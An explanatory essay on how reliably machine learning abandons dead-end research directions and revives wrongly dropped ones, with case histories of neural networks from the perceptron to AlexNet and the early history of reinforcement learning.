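# How reliably machine learning drops dead ends and revives wrongly abandoned ideas

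## What counts as a dead end, and why the errors are hard to count

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that builds programs by fitting them to data instead of writing their rules by hand. A research direction is a family of methods or questions that many people work on for years. Some directions flourish for decades. Many fade, and a few of those return long afterwards and take over large parts of the field. These returns suggest that researchers sometimes drop ideas they should have kept. Researchers also sometimes keep working on ideas that lead nowhere, and it is hard to say how often either mistake happens.

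Five directions come up throughout this history. Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, usually written by people, and reasons by manipulating them. A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections that carry adjustable numbers, and training gradually changes those numbers to improve the outputs. A recurrent network is a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. A transformer is a neural network that relates all the items in a passage directly to one another. Google researchers introduced this design in 2017, and it underlies today's large language models. Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it try actions and giving it rewards or penalties, so that it comes to favour the actions that lead to rewards.

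### How a direction lives and dies

A research direction usually starts with a handful of papers, and then the people working on it need somewhere to meet. They often meet at workshops, which are small meetings that run alongside a big conference, but few proposed workshops are accepted. NeurIPS (2026), one of the field's leading conferences, accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals. The rate for full papers is similar. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, or 24.52%. A single rejection doesn't end a direction, but new doctoral students have little reason to join one whose papers keep getting rejected.

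Researchers do much of the sorting with benchmarks, which are shared datasets with an agreed score for ranking methods. Benchmarks appeared in the late 1950s, faded in the 1970s and came back in the late 1980s, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) traces the comeback to Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, the US defence research agency. He proposed in 1985 that teams run their programs on data they had never seen, with the grant going to the most accurate program. Beating the best existing score has since become what *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls the "iron rule" of machine learning, the main way to justify a new method. This allows quick decisions about methods, but they are sometimes wrong. *Position: Ideas Should be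 the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites studies in which a method's lead depended on the choice of test set, or in which random variation between training runs was large enough to obscure the reported gain.

Funding also matters. In 1963 DARPA gave MIT $2.2 million with few conditions, and much of it went to Marvin Minsky, a leading figure in early AI. By 2022, according to Koch and Peterson's figures, the US government was spending more than $6 billion a year on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion, so a direction that interests none of those companies now has a much smaller pool of money to draw on. Funding also pays for students, who have know-how that never gets into papers. Once students are no longer trained in a direction, a later researcher who tries the method from the published description alone may get worse results than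 the method can produce.

Research directions seldom end on a particular day. Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people from across the field's history and estimated publication rates for five AI approaches from 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. Work on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while work on the rival methods stayed roughly level and so shrank as a share of the fast-growing field. Submissions and acceptances at machine learning journals and conferences grew more than fourfold between 2011 and 2021, according to Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog in *The Missing Interdiscipline*. A direction that produced a steady 100 papers a year through that decade would have lost over three quarters of its share, even if no researchers had left it.

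The field has dropped these older methods if we measure by their share of research, but not if we count the people working on them, and perhaps not if we look at use outside research, since working data scientists still rely on many of them. Funding can also fall while participation grows. American and British funders cut AI budgets in the mid-1970s, a period remembered in the field as an "AI winter", yet the historian Thomas Haigh found that the main professional interest group for AI in the United States grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Any count of dropped directions therefore depends on the measure and threshold chosen.

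### Two errors, each with a date attached

Suppose that a research direction is either good or a dead end, and that the field either keeps working on it or drops it. The field can then make two kinds of error. Mistaken abandonment means dropping a direction that was worth further work, and mistaken persistence means continuing with one that was not.

A research direction can fail for years because the idea is bad, or because computers are too slow and data too scarce, and at the time the two cases look much alike. So a direction should count as a dead end only if it would not be worth further work even with the computing power, data and tools that later become available. This is hard to judge because it depends on what would happen if the work continued.

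Speech recognition shows why the strictness matters. A hidden Markov model is a statistical model that infers a sequence nobody can observe directly, such as the words someone spoke, from a noisy recorded sequence, such as the sound. These models dated from the 1960s. John Makhoul, who helped build the later systems, told Koch and Peterson that linguists who favoured theory derided the models as "dumb engineering". In 1987 DARPA ran its first speech competition between a hidden Markov model and a rule-based symbolic system from Carnegie Mellon University. The statistical model won narrowly, to everyone's surprise. The next year five more teams entered, and it beat the rule-based system decisively. Koch and Peterson attribute the earlier scorn largely to computers too weak, and digital data too scarce, to train models with so many parameters. A sceptic in 1970 was therefore more or less right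 about what the method could do at the time, but wrong about what it could do with more computing power and data.

The philosophers Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025) use an economic model in which pursuing an idea can become justified because the expected value of the knowledge rises or because the expected practical cost falls. For example, a hypothetical idea with a one-in-ten chance of a payoff worth 50 has an expected value of 5, so it isn't worth trying at a cost of 10. If cheaper computers bring the cost down to 2, it becomes worth trying, even though its chance of success and its payoff are the same as before.

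Abandoning a direction can therefore turn out to be a mistake even if nobody used bad judgment. Researchers may drop it for good reasons, and the error may begin only later, when the necessary resources become available and nobody returns to it. This also makes delays hard to measure. The hidden Markov model was neglected for about two decades if we count from the 1960s, or for a shorter period, which nobody has established, if we count from when computers became fast enough to train it well.

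Although a later success can show that a direction was good, continued failure can't quite prove it dead, because the resources it needs may still become available. Any list of dead ends is therefore provisional, and one made in 1985 would have included some of the methods that now dominate the field.

### Three things that people call revival

A revival is the return of a dropped direction to wide use, and people apply the word to at least three different events.

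Sometimes a method returns essentially unchanged. The hidden Markov model comes close, since according to Koch and Peterson the main changes by 1987 were in the machines and the data. This kind of return is the best evidence that a method was wrongly abandoned, or at least that researchers took too long to go back to it.

Sometimes an abandoned method returns after someone supplies a part it lacked. Neural networks, the standard example of a revival, returned in the 1980s with a procedure for training several layers at once. In such cases it is harder to tell whether abandoning the method was a mistake. If the missing part came from the few people who kept working on the method, a larger group might have found it sooner, and the field lost time by leaving. If the part came from somewhere else, the field may have lost very little by waiting.

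Sometimes only the name or the goal of an abandoned direction returns. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs published a letter that compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. His criticism largely ended funding for the area until the mid-1980s, apart from one more attempt with symbolic methods between 1972 and 1975. When DARPA returned to the goal, the statistical approach won. Speech recognition had revived, but it would be wrong to conclude that the rule-based systems of the early 1970s had deserved more money. The share of directions that revive therefore depends on how a historian defines them, from almost none under narrow definitions to nearly all under broad ones.

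### One hundred invented directions

Even with every definition settled, the errors are hard to count, as an invented example illustrates. A field has 100 directions, of which 80 are dead ends and 20 are good. It drops 70 of the dead ends and 8 of the good directions.

| | Field keeps | Field drops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good directions | 12 | 8 (mistaken abandonment) | 20 |
| Dead ends | 10 (mistaken persistence) | 70 | 80 |
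| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The true rate of mistaken abandonment is 8 in 20, or 40%. The true rate of mistaken persistence is 10 in 80, or 12.5%. The field later revives 3 of the 8 good directions it dropped.

A historian looking back from this point sees 78 dropped directions and 3 revivals. The other 5 good directions are among the 75 that never came back, and they look no different from the 70 dead ends. Dividing revivals by dropped directions gives 3 in 78, under 4%, which makes the field look almost infallible. A more careful historian compares the revivals with all the directions now known to be good. If the 12 good directions in the "keeps" column have proved themselves by then, that gives 3 in 15, or 20%, when the true figure is 8 in 20, or 40%. Only 3 of the 8 wrongly dropped ideas came back, but those are the only ones either historian can name, so both may conclude that good ideas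 always come back.

The 3 revivals the historian sees are consistent with very different true rates. If all 75 unrevived directions were dead ends, the rate would be 3 in 15, or 20%. If 20 of the 75 were good, the rate would be 23 in 35, or about 66%.

The same table shows that a field can wrongly drop two in every five of its good directions even when most of the directions it drops were rightly dropped. After the 3 revivals, only 5 of the remaining 75 abandoned directions are good, so a researcher who revives one at random has a 14 in 15 chance of picking a bad one.

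Mistaken persistence is hard to count for a different reason. While researchers are still working on the 10 dead ends, these look like good directions that need more time. Once researchers give up on them, they go in the "drops" column, where they look like correct decisions unless someone records how many years it took to drop them.

### Why famous revivals are a biased sample

The popular history of science leaves out many good ideas that were never recognised and bad ideas that once had wide support. People often cite Gregor Mendel, whose work on heredity waited three decades for recognition, as proof that the truth prevails in the end. Scientific American's *The Empty Half of the Glass May Also Be Full* objects that such stories reflect a selection bias, since there must have been many valuable ideas that nobody ever recognised. The objection is sound, although "many" is a guess, because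 unrecognised ideas can't be counted. MIT Technology Review's *Scientific History and the Lessons for Today's Emerging Ideas* (2012), on the work of the historian Helge Kragh, describes wrong ideas in late nineteenth-century physics that were widely supported at the time and that almost everyone has since forgotten.

Random sampling is better than picking examples by hand, but the result still depends on the source, as a dispute in the philosophy of science shows. Larry Laudan's 1981 list of a dozen discarded theories and entities, among them phlogiston and the ether, helped to persuade many philosophers that the history of science consists mostly of abandoned theories. Mizrahi, in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, replies that Laudan picked the list by hand to make a case. Mizrahi instead drew 40 entries at random from 1,046 in three Oxford reference works and found 32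 theoretical posits that scientists still accept, 3 that they have abandoned and 5 that they dispute. But these are present-day reference works, two of them dictionaries of chemistry and physics, and such books mostly cover what scientists now believe. They do include discarded theories, though surely at a lower rate than the journals of those theories' own day. Sampling from a current machine learning textbook would similarly make it look as if the field hardly ever errs.

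Weaknesses in machine learning's own histories make the field's errors harder to count. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog surveyed more than 40 of these histories and judged the popular accounts and reflective essays largely biased. Practitioners typically write these from their own experience and focus on the parts they were close to, and people whose direction won probably write more of them. The research literature is also skewed toward what was publishable. According to *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue that tries to collect observations about AI models, such observations get recognition only if they become full papers. An account of why a method failed often stays in an appendix or a notebook. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) proposes a regular outlet for one kind of negative finding.

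Machine learning has grown so quickly that most of the directions researchers have ever dropped were dropped recently. These have had only a few years to come back, so a low count of revivals among them is still weak evidence that researchers were right to drop them.

In one small setting, an observer can see wrongly abandoned ideas directly. Some AI systems now do machine learning research themselves, writing and running training code and choosing which earlier attempt to develop next, and they keep a full log. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) follows three cases in which such a system tried a sound idea, got a low score because of a fault in the run, such as too high a learning rate or a broken split of the validation data, and moved on because it judged by the score alone. The system then either lost the idea for good or returned to a poorer version of it many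 steps later. These cases show that one faulty experiment can be enough to make a system abandon a sound idea if it judges only by the score. But three illustrative cases cannot give a rate, and what happens in a search program may not happen in a community of scientists.

The human field has no such log, and each available kind of evidence covers a different part of the table. Case histories can show why researchers left a direction and what brought them back, but almost by construction they cover the 3 revivals and omit the 5 good directions that stayed abandoned. Controlled re-evaluations, in which researchers run old and new methods under equal conditions, are the most direct way to examine the 75, since they can find a dropped method that still competes or a celebrated one that never had the advantage its papers reported. Citation and career data cover whole populations and so supply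 denominators, but they measure attention rather than merit. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog say that histories built on numbers can identify a trend but usually cannot explain it.

Experiments on peer review measure how much acceptance depends on chance, and interviews with researchers can uncover failures that nobody published. Theoretical models of how a field divides its effort can show which incentives would produce each error, but not how common either error is. Tests of forecasting examine whether anyone could have told the 8 from the 70 when the field dropped them, which is the question that matters most to someone choosing a direction today.

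## Case history: neural networks, dropped twice and revived twice

Researchers left neural networks in large numbers in the mid-1960s, came back in the late 1980s, drifted away again in the 1990s and returned after 2012. Further work clearly proved worthwhile, so in hindsight both departures look like mistakes. But the people who left did not necessarily judge badly. Nobody in the 1960s knew how to train a network with several layers, and by the 1990s, when researchers had learned how, they still had too little data and computing power to get good results.

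### One threshold unit, and what it cannot compute

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, built the perceptron in the late 1950s. Its basic part is a threshold unit, which multiplies each input by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Rosenblatt's first machine had a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors, 512 intermediate units and 8 output units. The wiring from the sensors to the intermediate units was random and fixed. Learning changed only the weights on the connections to the output units, which small motors adjusted by turning dials.

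To train the machine, an operator showed it a pattern and supplied the right answer. If the machine answered wrongly, it raised or lowered the weights on the active connections by a fixed amount to move its output towards the right answer. Rosenblatt's convergence theorem guarantees that if any setting of the weights performs the task, this procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections. Marvin Minsky, who became the perceptron's best-known critic, later expressed "tremendous admiration" for Rosenblatt's having guessed this.

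But for some tasks, no such setting exists. The standard example is exclusive-or, a function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is on. Four conditions would have to hold for a single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ to compute it.

| Inputs | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

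Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. That contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works, regardless of training.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This hidden unit can have a weight of 1 from each input and a threshold of 1.5, so that it switches on only when both inputs are on. The output unit then has a weight of 1 from each input, a weight of −2 from the hidden unit and a threshold of 0.5. When one input is on, the output unit receives 1 and switches on. When both are on, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off, as it does when both inputs are off.

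These numbers are easy to choose by hand but much harder to find by training, because a training example gives the correct value for the output unit but not for the hidden one.

Researchers knew about these limits by the early 1960s. For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and read their papers and reports. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks. Hawkins added that several layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate ones. Rosenblatt's 1962 book listed fifteen open problems, including how to train the earlier connections efficiently and how to separate a figure from its background. Rosenblatt put the second of these among the "most baffling impediments" to further progress.

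*Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks* (Liu, 2024) traces the knowledge back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of threshold units can compute any logical function, including exclusive-or. Minsky's doctoral thesis of 1954 was full of such networks. The popular story that researchers gave up on neural networks after a 1969 book revealed the exclusive-or problem therefore can't be right.

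### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

In their book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, who both favoured symbolic AI, analysed perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable weights. They required each intermediate unit to take input from only a small part of the grid. Without some such restriction the analysis would be trivial, because an intermediate unit that took input from the whole grid could compute the answer itself.

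Two of their results became famous. A perceptron needs at least one intermediate unit connected to the entire grid to compute whether the number of lit points is odd or even. Exclusive-or is the two-point case. A perceptron also needs units connected to more and more points, without limit, as the grid grows to compute whether a figure is all in one piece.

The second result has a short proof for units that each take input from only a small disc. It uses a long figure in two pieces, drawn so that a change at either end joins the pieces but both changes together split it again. No disc covers both ends, so each change adds a fixed amount to the perceptron's total whether or not the other change is made. The total must be at or below the threshold for the original figure and above it after either change alone, so both amounts are positive. With both changes the total is higher still, so the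 perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as a single piece. This is the same contradiction as for exclusive-or, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

The theorems are sound, but Minsky and Papert proved nothing about learning in networks with several adjustable layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem.

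David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied to Minsky and Papert in a 1970 review. He pointed out that people can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots either, and that perceptron researchers had only ever regarded the single layer as a "temporary handhold". This was fair, but Block had only promising preliminary work on larger networks and no reliable way to train them. Minsky and Papert could show that ordinary computer programs solved both of their problems with very little memory.

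### Why the researchers left

Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford, and the doctoral student Marcian Hoff had developed a different training rule by 1960. It compares the desired answer with the weighted sum before the threshold turns that sum into one of two values. The rule changes each connection's weight by η(t − s)v, where t is the desired answer, s is the sum, v is the input on that connection and η is a small constant. Bigger errors cause bigger corrections. Widrow and Hoff called the rule LMS, for least mean squares, because it reduces the average squared error over many examples.

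Widrow's group then combined many units into a larger machine with up to 1,000 adjustable weights. Its first layer could learn, but its second was a fixed majority vote. The group wanted both layers to learn, and in 1962 Widrow reported some success with a tiny network in which three units fed a fourth. The rule of thumb was to change as few first-layer units as possible and adjust the second layer only if that failed. It came with no guarantee, and the group never found a general rule. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and gave this as the main reason for stopping.

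Meanwhile, LMS was succeeding in other fields. By 1967 Widrow's group was using it in antennas that learned to reduce their sensitivity in the direction of a jamming signal. Engineers at Bell Labs used adaptive filters to cancel echoes on long-distance calls and to correct for the distortion on each telephone line. Widrow said this correction let modems send four times as much data. He described the adaptive filter as a neural network with one neuron, and said even the cheapest modems contained one. His group quietly changed the name of its basic unit from "adaptive linear neuron" to "adaptive linear element" because neural networks were no longer popular.

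It is hard to call it a mistake for Widrow's group to have left neural networks. The group moved from a problem it could not solve to one where its algorithm provably worked, and millions of people got better telephone lines as a result. Any estimate of what the field lost in its years away from neural networks should subtract the value of the work people did instead.

The other large group in California, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), began after Rosenblatt visited in about 1959 to look for engineers who could build better adjustable weights. Charles Rosen's team started on a small contract from the Office of Naval Research and won a much larger one from the US Army in 1960. The team built Minos, which had more weights than any other neural network machine of the period. Even so, when Nils Nilsson interviewed for a job at SRI in 1961, a researcher there warned him that work on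 neural networks was "premature" and could damage his reputation. Liu takes this episode from Nilsson's history of AI.

By 1965 or 1966 the Army money was running out and nobody at SRI had found a way to train a second layer. The group hired one of Minsky's former students to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and turned to Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its own movements. Rosen took a year and a half to two years to sell the project to ARPA (now DARPA), partly because some people there disliked perceptrons and knew what the group had been working on.

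Funding pushed researchers the same way. Marvin Denicoff, who managed such grants at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that the office worked with sums of $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA could spend hundreds of thousands or millions. Rosenblatt never got money on the scale of ARPA's 1963 grant to MIT, but it is unclear how much he did get. Richard O'Brien, a colleague at Cornell, said in a 1971 tribute that the grants had once come to hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, until the money "melted like summer snow". He blamed a rule attached to the 1970 defence budget that required research to have direct military relevance. Denicoff, however, was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before 1969.

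More money might not have helped much. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt from the same office, thought a larger machine would have been pointless at the time. Rosenblatt did complete one more machine, a room-sized speech recogniser with four layers and 12,000 weights. According to Liu, by the time it was ready, digital computers could simulate such a network faster than the machine could run it. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons until he died in a boating accident in 1971.

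### Did the book matter?

Olazaran and Liu read these events differently. Minsky and Papert's theorems covered networks with one layer, and Olazaran argues that they gave no logical reason to give up on networks with several. In Olazaran's view, people drew that conclusion anyway because symbolic AI had the funding, the computers and the growing institutions. The belief that no credible alternative existed then helped to legitimise symbolic AI. There is strong evidence of this from 1976, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, listed the absence of competing hypotheses as support for their own.

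Papert came to agree in part, and complained in 1988 that a scientific culture set up for "global judgement of mechanisms" had turned the book into a proof that neural networks were universally bad. In *One AI or Many?*, on the Daily Papert website, he says both sides of the dispute wrongly assume that a mechanism shared by many systems explains all of them. He admits he is not a neutral observer.

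Liu puts more weight on timing, people and the missing algorithm. By 1969 Widrow's group and SRI had both left the field. McCulloch and Pitts died that year, and Rosenblatt died two years later. Michael Arbib, a neural network researcher whom Liu quotes, thought funding priorities and academic fashion had already shifted by the time the book came out.

Liu and Olazaran disagree less than it might seem, since Olazaran also dates the crisis to the mid-1960s. He treats the book as a final contribution to it and adds that Minsky's arguments had circulated for years before the book appeared. The evidence favours Liu's account of why people left. Speaking in about 1989, Widrow, Rosen and Nilsson all mentioned their failure to train networks with several layers. The solution was known by then, so hindsight may have shaped their memories, but Hawkins in 1961 and Nilsson in a 1965 book had described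 the same obstacle at the time. Minsky's influence was real too, and Rosen complained that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business".

Olazaran's account better explains why so few people returned to neural networks. Someone found a way to train networks with several layers in the 1970s, but hardly anyone was interested.

### An algorithm that several people found

A threshold unit's output jumps from 0 to 1. A very small change to one of its weights usually leaves the output exactly the same, so there is no way to tell which direction of change would help. Backpropagation, the method that eventually solved the problem, replaces the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve. A unit that receives a sum s outputs o = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and the slope of that curve is o(1 − o). Training then repeats four steps.

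1. Run an example through the network and record every unit's output.
2. For each output unit, with desired answer t, compute an error signal δ = (t − o) × o(1 − o).
3. For each hidden unit, multiply the error signal of every unit it feeds by the weight of the connection between them, add up the results, and multiply the total by the hidden unit's own slope, o(1 − o).
4. Change each weight by η × (the error signal of the receiving unit) × (the output of the sending unit).

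The third step assigns each hidden unit a share of the error in proportion to its effect on the units after it, which Hawkins and Widrow had no way to do. The fourth step has the same form as LMS, so Widrow's group already had part of the method. Widrow later judged that the group's sharp thresholds had ruled out the rest.

In 1962 Rosenblatt described the intuitive idea as "back-propagating error correction", but he had no general algorithm for it. Control engineers were using closely related mathematics by the 1960s. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, saw in the early 1970s that this mathematics could train neural networks. By his own account, he took the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 as a way around the limits described in *Perceptrons*, and Minsky turned him away, saying everybody knew neurons were all-or-nothing devices. Werbos's thesis committee first found the work too complicated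 and then, after he simplified it, too slight for a Harvard doctorate. He got his degree in 1974 by applying the method to political forecasting, and a later proposal to use it on neural networks also failed.

David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France had each worked out a similar method by 1985. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the version that caught on. Rumelhart told Olazaran that he had not heard of Werbos until well after they published.

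Liu recounts that even Hinton at first resisted the method, arguing that it could not make hidden units differ from one another because units that start out identical receive identical corrections. Random starting weights solve this problem. Hinton also expected training to get stuck in poor solutions, and he preferred a rival design of his own. In his first test, the hidden weights did not look as he expected, and he nearly gave up on the method before noticing that the error was zero.

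Minsky, Papert and Liu disagree about whether the neural network revival of the 1980s could have happened fifteen years sooner. Minsky told Olazaran that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive. Papert, his co-author, wrote that the influential demonstrations of the 1980s "could have been done in 1970 with ease". Liu grants that backpropagation is the one case where the lack of an idea really held back progress, but doubts that anyone could have done much with it in the 1970s.

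A rough calculation supports Papert. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The network had 64,660 connections, and they passed 7,291 images through it 23 times. At about six arithmetic operations per connection per image, training took about 65 billion operations. A computer doing a million operations a second, which the fastest machines of the late 1960s exceeded, would have needed about 18 hours. The work would have been possible then, but difficult and expensive, because few researchers could get that much time on such a machine, and they would have needed many trial runs and thousands of digitised images.

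Abandoning neural networks in 1965 was reasonable, since several capable groups had tried the obvious next step and failed. The indifference to Werbos is harder to defend. Researchers had known for a decade that the lack of a training algorithm was the obstacle, and testing his solution on small problems would have taken little effort.

### The revival of the 1980s and the second decline

Neural networks returned quickly. According to figures Olazaran collected, the research community grew from about 200 people in 1986 to 1,200 in 1988. A meeting in 1985 drew 60 participants, and the main conference of 1988 drew 2,200. At a 1986 meeting, a speaker mentioned something Widrow had done in 1963, and Widrow had to raise his hand and introduce himself because nobody had recognised him.

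DARPA returned to neural networks more cautiously. A study it sponsored led to a 1988 proposal for $390 million over eight years, but the agency approved $33 million over 28 months. Its deputy director for research called the programme a gamble, based on the belief that "large neural nets on large problems will show large performance", and said the theory was not good enough to support this. Papert, a critic of neural networks, made a similar objection, noting that the new results all came from toy problems and that no analysis showed they would hold for problems of realistic size.

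For the next twenty years, the sceptics were largely winning this argument. Networks with many layers trained badly because the slope o(1 − o) from the third step above is never more than a quarter, so an error signal tends to shrink at each layer it passes back through. With weights of around 1, five layers reduce the signal to less than a thousandth of its size, and the earliest layers barely learn. People also had to adjust many training settings by experience, and two runs from different random starting weights could end in different places.

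The support vector machine, which Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues developed at Bell Labs in the early 1990s, had none of these problems. It separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them, and a mathematical device called a kernel lets that boundary curve. Training has a single best solution, which standard methods reliably find, and theory relates the margin to the errors to expect on new data. Vapnik bet a colleague, Larry Jackel, that sensible people would have stopped using neural networks by 2005.

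Neural networks had no clear advantage over support vector machines in test scores. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues compared methods on a standard set of 60,000 handwritten training digits. Their best-known convolutional network, a design in which small groups of weights scan across the whole image, had an error rate of 0.95%, compared with 1.1% for a support vector machine with no built-in knowledge of images. When both kinds of method were also trained on distorted copies of the digits, each reached 0.8%. Neural networks of this kind were by then reading millions of bank cheques a day, so they had not failed. But the support vector machine was about as accurate and much easier to use and understand, so it was a sensible choice for a new doctoral student.

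The comparison could not show how the two methods would perform with a thousand times more computing power and far more varied images. Neural networks turned out to have an advantage that grew with scale, which a benchmark of small greyscale digits was poorly suited to detect.

### The few who stayed, and AlexNet

A few researchers carried on. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes them as having "toiled for decades". Canada was unusually supportive. Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987 with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funds long-term projects. In 2004 the institute backed a programme, directed by Hinton, that included LeCun, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and others. The small budget paid for regular meetings among people whose papers were often unwelcome at the main conferences.

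In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues showed that they could train a network of many layers by first training each layer separately on unlabelled data. This drew attention back to deep networks, though later work showed that such pretraining was largely unnecessary. A simpler unit outputs zero for negative sums and the sum itself for positive ones. Its slope is exactly 1 whenever it is active, so it does not shrink the error signal. Kunihiko Fukushima had used such units in Japan in 1969.

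Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released ImageNet in 2009, a collection of millions of photographs that they had gathered from the web and paid online workers to label. The annual competition based on it used 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Programs made five guesses for each test image, and the main score was the share of images for which all five were wrong. The 2011 winner, which used hand-designed features, had an error rate of about 26%.

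In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. That result came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger set of images, but a single network with an error rate of about 18% would still have won easily. AlexNet had 60 million weights and trained for five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games, which happen to be good at the arithmetic that neural networks need. Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, calls this kind of luck the hardware lottery. The surge in neural network papers began the following year.

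AlexNet was close in design to LeCun's networks of the late 1980s. It had more layers, simpler units, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network relies less on any one of them. The biggest difference was size. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, several million times as many as training the postal-code network. A good workstation of the mid-1990s could do perhaps a hundred million operations a second, so it would have needed about 150 years to train AlexNet.

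This makes it hard to blame the researchers of 1995 for leaving. They could not have run the experiment that would have proved them wrong, partly because the images for it did not exist. Graphics cards became reasonably easy to program in 2007, and ImageNet appeared in 2009. Counting from those dates, the field took three to five years to correct itself. A Swiss group was already winning image recognition contests with large networks on graphics cards in 2011, which shortens the delay further.

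However, if more people had been working on neural networks in 2000, they might have noticed Fukushima's units sooner, and might have built a large image collection because they had a method that could use one. There is no way to test this. Liu is less worried about losing ideas, arguing that they are easy to come by and that people keep reinventing them until they work. Backpropagation fits that description well, but it is one of the ideas that survived. Between 1987 and 2006, neural network research depended on a few dozen stubborn people and modest Canadian funding to survive, and a good idea without either could easily have been lost for much longer.

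## Case history: reinforcement learning, from neglect to the training of reasoning models

In the late 1950s, most people interested in reinforcement learning drifted into a neighbouring problem, apparently without noticing, whereas researchers left neural networks because of an obstacle they had identified. Those who returned to reinforcement learning in the late 1970s found almost nobody working on it. It has since had two celebrated successes with games, and after each, well-informed people doubted that the success would carry over to anything else. It is now the standard way to train language models to reason.

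### Learning from a score

Supervised learning, which trained the networks of the previous section, gives the program the right answer for every example, whereas reinforcement learning gives it only a score. In Communications of the ACM's *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, Andrew Barto, one of the founders of the modern field, compares this to a film-maker seeing only the percentage of favourable reviews. Film-makers can't tell from that number what would have made the film better, so they have to experiment with different films.

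Scores also tend to come late. A program that loses a game after forty moves gets one penalty at the end, even if only the twelfth move was bad. The difficulty is dividing the credit for a result among the many decisions that led to it. Marvin Minsky, who later criticized perceptrons, named this the credit assignment problem in 1961.

Temporal-difference learning deals with the problem through prediction. The program keeps an estimate V of how well things will go from each position, and after every move it shifts the estimate for the old position towards the estimate for the new one:

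V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the old position, s′ the new one, r any reward received on the way, and α the size of the correction. The number γ discounts later rewards and can be 1 in a game where only the result matters.

Suppose all estimates start at 0.5 and α is 0.5. The program passes through position X, then position Y, and then wins, for a reward of 1. The estimate for X stays at 0.5 because Y had the same estimate. The estimate for Y rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. In the next game the program again goes from X to Y, and the estimate for X rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.625 before the game is over. If the program then blunders and loses, the loss lowers the estimate for Y but does not yet change the estimate for X. Over many games, the estimates fall mainly for positions close to the blunder.

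### How the field mislaid trial and error

Trial and error was among the earliest ideas in AI. Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" in 1948, and in 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated a neural network that learned by trial and error. A year later they had moved on to recognising patterns from labelled examples. Barto and his former student Richard Sutton see this as the start of a long confusion between the two kinds of learning. Frank Rosenblatt and Bernard Widrow, for example, wrote about rewards and punishments, but their machines needed someone to supply the right answer. Many researchers mistakenly thought they were studying trial and error, so few noticed how little research on it there was.

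There were exceptions. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that improved by playing against itself, using a method close to temporal-difference learning, and Donald Michie built a noughts-and-crosses player out of matchboxes and coloured beads. In 1973 Widrow and two colleagues devised a rule for learning from success and failure and applied it to blackjack, but Widrow did not pursue it. In 1974 Ian Witten submitted a paper containing a temporal-difference rule to a journal. Barto and Sutton came across the paper in 1981, while they were finishing their own version of the rule.

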